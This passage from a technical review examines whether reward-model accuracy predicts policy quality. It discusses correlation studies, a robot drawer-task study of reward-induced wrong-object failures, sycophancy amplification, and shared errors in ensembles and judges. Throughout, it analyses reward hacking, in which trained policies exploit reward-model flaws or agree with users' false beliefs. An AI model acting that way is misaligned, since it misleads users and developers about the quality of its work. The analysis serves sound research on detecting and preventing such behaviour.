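That correlation depends mostly on the two Athene models, which rank first and second on both measures. Among the other seven models, it is 0.28. The Athene models belong in the analysis because a useful score should identify the best reward models. But they come from the same family, so the main evidence that accuracy predicts policy quality is, in effect, that one family did well on both. Several of the benchmark's authors also developed the Athene models.

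Frick and colleagues also found a negative correlation for the older RewardBench, but they had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. A benchmark can look useless if researchers study only models that did well on it, just as height may not predict performance among professional basketball players. Their result is good evidence against using RewardBench to choose among its top models, but weak evidence about whether it can identify bad ones.

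Frick and colleagues also found, perhaps more usefully, that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted policy quality better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. The explanation is plausible, but this correlation also comes from nine policies and is the best of several they tried.

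### The right answer for the wrong reason

More recent reward models often write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these *generative reward models*, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, programming, instruction following and general conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

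The two reward models differed in their reasons for choosing answers. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user has frozen up during a presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to use bullet points instead of expressing sympathy. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

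Lai and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter score, which counts a reward model's choice as correct only if its reasons also match a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable language model, wrote or compiled the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched. Across the reward models they used for training, the stricter score had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average performance of the resulting policies, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

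Only seven reward models were tested, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for much of the large difference between the two scores. Without it, the correlation on HelpSteer3 rises from 0.37 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and falls from 0.95 to 0.90 for the stricter score. Ordinary accuracy predicted the results of training well for the six closely related reward models but badly for RRM-32B, which came from a different source. That failure matters more than the six successes to a developer comparing reward models from different sources.

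The other six were two Qwen3 models and four reward models trained from them. Lai and colleagues had trained two of those four to do well on the stricter score, using explanations from Gemini 3 Pro as a guide. Learning from a more capable model could improve a reward model in many ways, so it may have led to both the better reasons and the better policies. The score might therefore predict less well for reward models that improved by other means.

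### The least accurate reward model

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran another recent test with *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark that measures whether reward models prefer answers that suit a particular user's needs over answers that are just as good in general but don't suit that user. They compared six reward models from two families, using each for best-of-sixteen sampling and for PPO on a small language model. A larger language model then graded the answers against each user's requirements.

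The rank correlation between accuracy and the results was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Both are higher than the correlations for two earlier personalized test sets, and the benchmark paper concludes that its accuracy score is a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. But neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.89 with six reward models.

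The paper also reports NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to ranking the best models correctly. For best-of-n sampling, NDCG was 0.92 out of a possible 1. With six models, a random order averages 0.70, and naming the best model correctly but ordering the other five at random averages 0.94. The high value therefore mainly reflects one correct prediction, that the most accurate reward model, InternLM2-7B, would produce the best results.

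The least accurate reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best results with both methods. Its accuracy averaged 54%, not much better than guessing, yet PPO training on it raised the policy's grade from 0.14 to 0.33. InternLM2-20B averaged 66% accuracy, but training on it lowered the grade to 0.08.

Ma and colleagues have only six observations of the link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training. They defend the small sample by pointing out that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs of answers in each of three subject areas. The confidence intervals are about three percentage points either way, and they conclude that the rankings are statistically robust. But these intervals apply only to the accuracy scores, not to the link between accuracy and the results of training.

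Developers may also train a model further after optimizing it on a reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that first learned from a reward model and then went through four more stages of reinforcement learning, for instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. They report that the first stage improved the model's reasoning far beyond matching people's preferences, and that later stages rarely undid earlier gains. For a developer who trains this way, the outcome to predict is the final model's behavior, but the experiments with language models described here measured policies right after optimization on the reward model.

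### Counting reward models instead of answers

The usual formula for a correlation's confidence interval shows how little these language-model experiments can establish if each reward model counts as one observation:

| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation with results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n | 10 | 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.94 |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 | 0.64 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
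| Frick and colleagues, reported correlation | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, stricter score on HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The formula is rough for samples this small, especially for the rank correlation in the last row. It also assumes that the reward models are independent. Frick and colleagues' nine reward models come from six families, and Ma and colleagues' six come from two. Reward models from one family tend to share training data and flaws, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

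None of the intervals has a lower limit that reaches 0.85, the level usually cited from IQWiG for a valid surrogate. The stricter score comes closest, but its developers tested it largely on their own reward models. All the estimates for ordinary accuracy are positive, so more accurate reward models probably tend to produce better policies. However, the intervals are too wide for a developer to judge how much better, or whether a lead of one or two percentage points is meaningful.

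## Why do reward models that pass their checks fail under optimization?

In the earlier food-poisoning example, the reward model's error on a one-in-a-million answer barely lowered its agreement score, yet training with a weak KL penalty made that answer nearly all of the policy's output. This shift follows a simple rule, so researchers can sometimes predict before training which kinds of output will become more common.

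### Which outputs become more common

Ideal training with a KL penalty of weight τ multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the proxy reward, and rescales the results. This follows because no small shift of probability between answers can improve the best policy. Moving a little probability from answer B to answer A changes the average proxy reward in proportion to r_A − r_B and the penalty in proportion to τ × (log k_A − log k_B), where k is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. At the best policy, these two changes must be equal for every pair of answers. Then r − τ log k is the same for all answers, which makes k proportional to e^(r/τ).

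Now sort the answers into kinds, such as good ones and bad ones. The share of each kind is multiplied by the average of e^(r/τ) within that kind, divided by the average over all answers. When optimization is weak, r/τ is small and e^(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, so the share is multiplied by roughly

1 + (mean reward of the kind − mean reward of all answers)/τ

Optimization makes a kind of answer more common if its mean proxy reward is above the mean for all answers. If the base policy produces many poor answers with low scores, they lower that overall mean, so a harmful kind of answer can become more common even if it scores below the good ones.

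When optimization is strong, the largest rewards dominate the average of e^(r/τ). The optimized model then mostly gives the highest-scoring answers, however rare they were before optimization.

### A reward model with 98% accuracy

Suppose a base policy gives three kinds of answer. The third kind, exploits, are worthless answers that score highly because of a flaw in the reward model:

| Kind of answer | Share under the base policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
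|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 1% | 0 | 1.5 |

This reward model passes the usual checks. Among pairs of answers with different true rewards, 98% consist of a good answer and a bad one, which it orders correctly. It fails only on the 2% that pair a good answer with an exploit. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.96. The effect of ideal training depends on 1/τ, which is larger when the penalty is weaker:

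| 1/τ | Good | Bad | Exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 11.2% | 4.6% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 71% |
| 3 | 87.8% | 4.3% | 7.9% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 35% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 1.5% | 12.7% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 11% |
| 10 | 25.2% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 1.37 | 0.25 | 0% |

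At any point in the table, a kind of answer's share is growing if its proxy reward is above the current average. The average starts at 0.52, so the shares of good answers and exploits both grow at first, while the share of bad answers shrinks. At a 1/τ of about 3.06, the average passes 1, the proxy reward of good answers, and their share starts to shrink. The true reward peaks there, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

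The last column shows why the initial check was misleading. The reward model stays the same, but training removes the bad answers that it easily separated from good ones. The bad answers that remain are mostly exploits, which it ranks too high. A developer who tracked the true reward could stop near the peak, but exploits would already be eight times as common as before. That might be acceptable if exploits are merely useless, but not if they are dangerous.

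Raising the exploits' proxy reward from 1.5 to 3 would leave accuracy at 98% but lower the true reward at a 1/τ of 3 from 0.88 to 0.11. Under best-of-n sampling, the average true reward would be the same in both cases: 0.90 with four drafts, 0.85 with sixteen and 0.37 with a hundred.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which an exploit makes up 2% of outputs and outscores the best answer by 0.02 points. With such a small lead, 1/τ would have to reach about 160 before the exploit became as common as the best answer.

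Reward models can also fail because real training approaches the ideal policy gradually. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a bad output can delay progress even if the best output has a higher proxy reward. If the bad output's proxy reward is above the policy's current average, training may move toward that output and stall there.

### Robots that learned to open the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) found that harmful behavior grew alongside success in robot policies. In the main task, the robot was instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The policy was trained on Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability that the robot succeeded from eight camera frames and the written instruction. If the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and failed to open the middle one, this counted as a *wrong-object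 failure*. The outcomes came from the simulator, so the counts did not depend on Robometer.

Before training, the policy made 512 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts | Average Robometer score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 88 | 0.64 |
| Wrong-object failure | 72 | 0.61 |
| Other failure | 352 | about 0.18 |
| All | 512 | 0.32 |

The standard check for such a reward model is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random success higher than a random failure. This is pairwise accuracy on pairs of one success and one failure. Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.85, but against wrong-object failures it was only 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. The overall figure was high because the other failures, on which the AUROC was 0.91, made up 83% of the total.

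The rule for weak optimization predicts that training will increase both successes and wrong-object failures, since both score far above the average of 0.32. These are the changes after training, in percentage points:

| Reward used for training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
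| Task completion, measured by the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row is the control, in which the true reward replaced the reward model. The training was otherwise the same, so the reward model caused the extra wrong-object failures. The difference between Robometer and the control was 9.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. When Luo and colleagues added three more runs for each reward, the difference was 8.3 points.

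The researchers tested each policy from the same starting conditions before and after training, so they could also compare individual attempts. They did this for another initial policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards. Over five Robometer runs, 302 attempts changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed the other way. Training mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, either the right one or a wrong one.

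The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers tested the first initial policy and three trained policies per reward, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8% of trials to 24% after training on Robometer, but only to 10% after training on task completion. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rewards is 4 to 25 percentage points. Success rose from 11% to 18% with Robometer and to 20% with task completion, so anyone tracking only the success rate would have judged both kinds of training an improvement.

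This resembles the ACCORD diabetes trial, where nonfatal heart attacks fell but cardiovascular deaths rose. In both cases, improvement on one outcome could hide a growing harm. This differs from the surrogate paradox, where the average outcome gets worse.

Stronger optimization also lowered the success rate. The experiment used a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into movements. In a restricted version, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training on task completion instead of Robometer's score produced 54 successes.

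### Predicting the failure before training

The rule requires only the initial policy's outputs and their scores, so it can serve as a check before training. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy once, label each attempt, score the attempts with the reward model, and see whether the harmful kind scores higher than the attempts it competes with. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

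The hard part is knowing which behavior a failure would replace, because that determines the right comparison. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it should be compared with the average over all attempts. The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block next to a decoy cube. The initial policy usually chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and those two outcomes should be compared with each other.

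Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, whichever cube it was. The researchers therefore predicted, before training, that errors would increase if the decoy was in the second position and was nearly the same red as the target:

| Arrangement | Prediction | Attempts that stacked the decoy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | More errors | 20% → 69% |
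| Target second, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys mixed | No increase | 18% → 0% |

The first two arrangements differ only in which cube is in which position, yet Robometer ruined the policy in one and removed the errors in the other. A single accuracy figure could not have predicted both results.

The third prediction also depended on combining the scores for the two decoy colors, because the policy had a single habit of choosing by position and used it with both. Applying the rule to each color separately would have wrongly predicted more errors with the near-red decoy.

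Comparing decoy stacks with the average over all attempts would also have been wrong, because it would have raised two false alarms. Decoy stacks averaged about 0.52 in the second arrangement, compared with 0.34 for all attempts, and 0.45 in the third, compared with 0.30. The researchers were able to choose the right comparison in advance only because they had studied how the initial policy behaved.

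The check was right in all nine studies where the researchers applied it. It predicted amplification in five and no amplification in four, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is better evidence than a correlation over nine reward models, because the researchers deliberately changed the conditions and predicted different results. But eight of the studies used some form of Robometer, and all nine used one of two tasks. The results strongly support the mechanism, but they are weaker evidence of how often the check would be right for an unfamiliar task.

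The check predicts the direction of a change in behavior better than its size. It reweights the initial drawer attempts until their average reward has risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, it predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-object failures, and the actual increase over eight runs was 10.2 points. For a success classifier trained on labeled attempts, it predicted a 33-point increase in successes, about twice the actual 16. Reweighting can only change how often existing behavior occurs, whereas training can also create new behavior.

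Other limits matter more for safety. Someone has to name the harmful behavior in advance and recognize it, using simulator data or by watching videos. The behavior also has to appear in the initial policy's attempts. Wrong-object failures made up 14% to 20% of attempts in these studies, but a failure that occurs 1% of the time has a 30% chance of not appearing in a sample of 120 attempts. The check also compares averages, so it can miss a kind of output that usually scores poorly but includes a few of the highest scores. Strong optimization would select mostly those high-scoring outputs.

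### A repair that removes the misplaced credit

The rule also suggests that a repair must lower the score of wrong-object failures relative to the attempts they compete with. Luo and colleagues did this by returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position after each simulated attempt, rendering the camera frames again and scoring the new frames with the same reward model.

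If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position, so the attempt no longer looked like progress. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on task completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained. On the physical robot, 11% of trials were wrong-object failures, compared with 24% for the original Robometer policies.

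Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes in the drawer task from 88 to 25. The initial policy had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair requires a simulator during training, because nobody can rewind a real kitchen after each attempt. It also removes evidence of side effects. If a robot opened the right drawer but knocked over a glass, the new frames would show the glass standing. The reward would no longer encourage the robot to move the wrong object, but wouldn't discourage it from doing so.

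### Agreement with false beliefs

The same rule applies to language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to study *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that ideal training changes the share of sycophantic answers by

covariance of agreement and e^(r/τ) ÷ average of e^(r/τ)

Under weak optimization, sycophancy on a given prompt grows if the base policy's answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than its answers that correct the user. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree. If the rewards are otherwise similar, a base policy that agrees half the time therefore changes about 25 times as much as one that agrees 1% of the time.

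The higher reward for agreement can come from the people who compared the answers. They may prefer agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the mistake. But the kind of answer they prefer more often doesn't necessarily have the higher average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of comparisons with each of nine corrections and 1% of comparisons with a tenth, so it wins 54% overall. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, its reward is only 0.4 points higher than that of each of the nine corrections but 4.6 points lower than that of the tenth, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

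Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 answers per prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

They then tested whether this difference predicted the direction of change in sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. As the number of drafts grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on prompts where corrections scored higher. A policy was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before.

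This is good evidence that the rule predicts the direction of change within groups of prompts, even for a reward model that favors the truth on most prompts. However, the researchers told the language model to agree or disagree when generating the 128 answers, so those answers may differ from what the base policy would write without that instruction. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from growing, but left testing it for later work. The penalty would require a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

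Developers have started to use similar predictions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting how common a behavior will become by multiplying its frequency before reinforcement learning by its average advantage under the reward. This has the same form as the rule for weak optimization. The developers used the predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and answers built from templates.

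*PoEM* (2026) combines policies already trained on other rewards to preview the effect of a new reward. The paper does not test whether this method predicts rare failures missing from its calibration sample.

### Errors without a practical limit

The proxy rewards in these examples all lie in a narrow range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when a reward model can make enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

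They treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, as with financial returns. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

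Suppose the probability that the base policy gives an answer with a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy could behave like the base policy 99% of the time and give answers that score above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gave answers that score above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the gain would be at least as large and the KL divergence would be about 0.0003. Nearly all its answers would be the same as before, so the true reward would barely change unless the rare answers were extremely good or bad.

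The trick fails if the scores are normally distributed, because extreme scores are then too rare. Giving answers that score above 1,000 just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

Light-tailed error that is independent of the true reward does little harm. The factor e^(r/τ) splits into e^(true reward/τ) × e^(error/τ), and because the error is independent of the true reward, the second part doesn't change the average true reward. The policy therefore gets the same average true reward as if it had trained on the true reward with the same τ, but it moves further from the base policy.

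In the three-answer example, the exploits' error is only 1.5 points, but it causes harm because it occurs only on worthless answers. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence of error on answer quality explains why policies trained on real reward models often get worse under strong optimization. It could also explain why some of Wen and colleagues' reward models departed from the curve for independent noise.

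A reward model can fail under optimization even if its errors average zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, scores are exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so the true reward levels off as selection gets stronger.

The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 answers from a language model, and searched directly for inputs with extreme scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's result on random text was ambiguous. The extreme inputs they found were very unlikely, so a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, and it would gain less than 0.03 in reward. But they could search only a tiny part of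 the possible text, and light tails don't rule out harm from dependent errors.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They concluded that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) later dropped the usual assumption that the error is independent of the true reward, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

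Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selecting for ever higher proxy reward keeps improving the true reward if the true reward and the proxy's error are both normally distributed and the true reward varies more than the error. This holds whatever the correlation between the true reward and the error. But as selection tightens, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected outputs falls to zero, so a correlation near zero among the highest-scoring outputs doesn't prove that optimization has stopped helping.

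In the other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest on the worst outputs. Selection then drives the true reward to its minimum. This happens faster when the tail is lighter, so judging the reward models by their tails alone would rank the more dangerous ones as safer.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large increases in probability more heavily. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise. One member of the family is a simple function of the χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their bound for correlated proxies.

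An experiment tested the idea on a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, the absolute value of each proxy score was raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, and its sign was kept. This preserves the order of all answers, so pairwise accuracy doesn't change. But with a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties it was much more stable.

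The experiment clearly shows that reward models with identical accuracy can produce different policies, but it is weaker evidence for the new penalty. Zhang and colleagues gave all the penalties the same weight, and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence at the orders they tested, so some of the stability may have come from a stronger penalty overall. They also deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed, and note that common public reward models appear roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

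## What does agreement between learned reward models show when the true reward is unknown?

Experiments on agreement scores need a reward function to treat as the true reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Developers usually have several learned reward models and can measure only how closely they agree with each other.

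Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to use EPIC distances between learned reward models. The first is to cluster the models by distance. They argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, because several methods have arrived at a similar result. The second uses the triangle inequality, by which the distance between two rewards is at most the sum of their distances to a third. If a developer knows that a reference reward is close to the true reward, any model close to the reference must also be fairly close to the true reward.

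### A reference in place of the truth

EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality if the developer uses the same coverage distribution for all of them:

distance from model to truth ≤ distance from model to reference + distance from reference to truth

Suppose the reference has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, a distance of 0.22, and a new reward model has a correlation of 0.95 with the reference, a distance of 0.16. The new model is then at most 0.38 from the true reward, so its correlation with the true reward is at least about 0.7.

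This can rule out bad models but can't help choose between good ones. With the same reference, a model 0.10 away from it could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.32 from the true reward, and a model 0.20 away could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.42, so the second model might be better.

The argument also needs a number for the last term, which the learned models can't supply. Gleave and colleagues propose a one-time effort to query the true reward and fit the reference to the answers, which makes sense for a benchmark that many people will use. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models that grade answers against a list of criteria. Its reference is a panel of stronger judges, which the paper treats as better than the training judge but not as the truth. Measured against human graders in medicine and science, the panel's members scored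 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each kind of verdict equally.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the triangle inequality applies to error rates. If the reference is wrong on 20% of criteria and a cheaper judge disagrees with it on 10%, the cheaper judge's error rate is between 10% and 30%.

Without such a check, the choice of reference can determine the result. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared two reference models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a reward model that agreed closely with one reference would tend to disagree with the other.

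### Three models that agree

The cluster argument works without a reference, but only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models each pick the worse of two answers on 10% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. They therefore agree on 73% of comparisons, and only about one in 730 of those unanimous verdicts is wrong. If they share all their errors, they always agree, and their verdict is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single model's.

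Most real cases probably lie in between. In the third row of this table, one common flaw fools all three models on 5% of comparisons, and their other errors are independent:

| Errors | Each model's error rate | Unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | One model's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 73% | 0.14% | 99% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
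| Half shared | 10% | 86% | 5.8% | 50% |
| Independent, better models | 5% | 86% | 0.015% | more than 99% |

The third and fourth rows would look the same to a developer who doesn't know the true reward. In both, all three models agree on 86% of comparisons and split two to one on the rest. But when all three agree, they are about 400 times as likely to be wrong in the third row as in the fourth.

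Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem is general. For any set of scores, adding some quantity to the true value of each answer and subtracting the same quantity from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. For example, if three models all give long answers two extra points, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were worth two points more. Nothing computed from the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or extra assumptions.

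Under EPIC's regret theorem, a small enough distance between two learned models would guarantee only that a policy trained on one also scores well under the other, and both models could still be wrong about the true reward.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the classic experiment on reward models that look interchangeable. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on people's preferences, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

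On test data, the 25 were nearly equal. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which of several summaries was best:

| Summaries to choose from | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
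| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

In best-of-n sampling with 64 summaries, the selected summary scored 2.2 points above the average according to the reward model used to select it, but only 1.7 points above according to models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretraining run. Reinforcement learning also made the reward models disagree more about the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

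If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues chose summaries using either one reward model or the average score of five, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the base policy's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90.0% with five from different pretraining runs.

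The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models it scored, so the researchers also used a language model that wasn't trained on those data. This second evaluator detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first. A reference trained on the same data as the candidates can share their errors, which is a practical reason to distrust arguments from the triangle inequality when nobody has checked the reference separately.

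Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They took five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed and tried two cautious rules for combining their scores. One used the lowest of the five scores, which protects the policy as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. The other subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average score.

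A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward and supplied the training labels. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of these labels. With both cautious rules, the true reward didn't decline even when best-of-n sampling chose among 12,500 answers. With simple averaging, it declined when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced the true reward.

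The difference between the two studies probably comes from the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, a systematic preference in the labels couldn't be an error, because the model that produced the labels also defined the true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, and the policies exploited errors that all the reward models shared. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. A policy trained to write factually accurate news summaries learned to write short ones that left out numbers. Averaging five reward models didn't prevent these changes, because all five models rewarded them.

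### Where shared errors come from

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement within an ensemble of reward models was only weakly related to error. They thought this might be because all the members came from the same pretrained model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give much more direct evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, one starting from Llama and the other from Gemma. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love". Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about achievement higher and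 those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and the original language models differed in the same way.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons, and even then models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed. These tests cover only a few values and mostly one-word answers, but they are a serious problem for the cluster argument. If five of a developer's seven reward models were based on Llama, the largest cluster would prefer freedom to love, and its size would reflect Llama's popularity.

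Comparing families can expose a bias only if some of them lack it. Preference data are a likely source of biases that all families share. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that people's preferred answers in these datasets tend to be longer, which teaches reward models to treat length as a sign of quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even the best current reward models have biases such as sycophancy and overconfidence.

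Language models that act as judges also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. One can convert such a correlation into the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Two recent studies used this formula:

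| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families, logic of sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, same judges, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges all came from different families, so choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Adding judges doesn't help much either, because at a correlation of 0.39, even an infinite panel would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges.

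The three frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) were 91% to 93% accurate, much like the models in the three-model example. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than the average judge.

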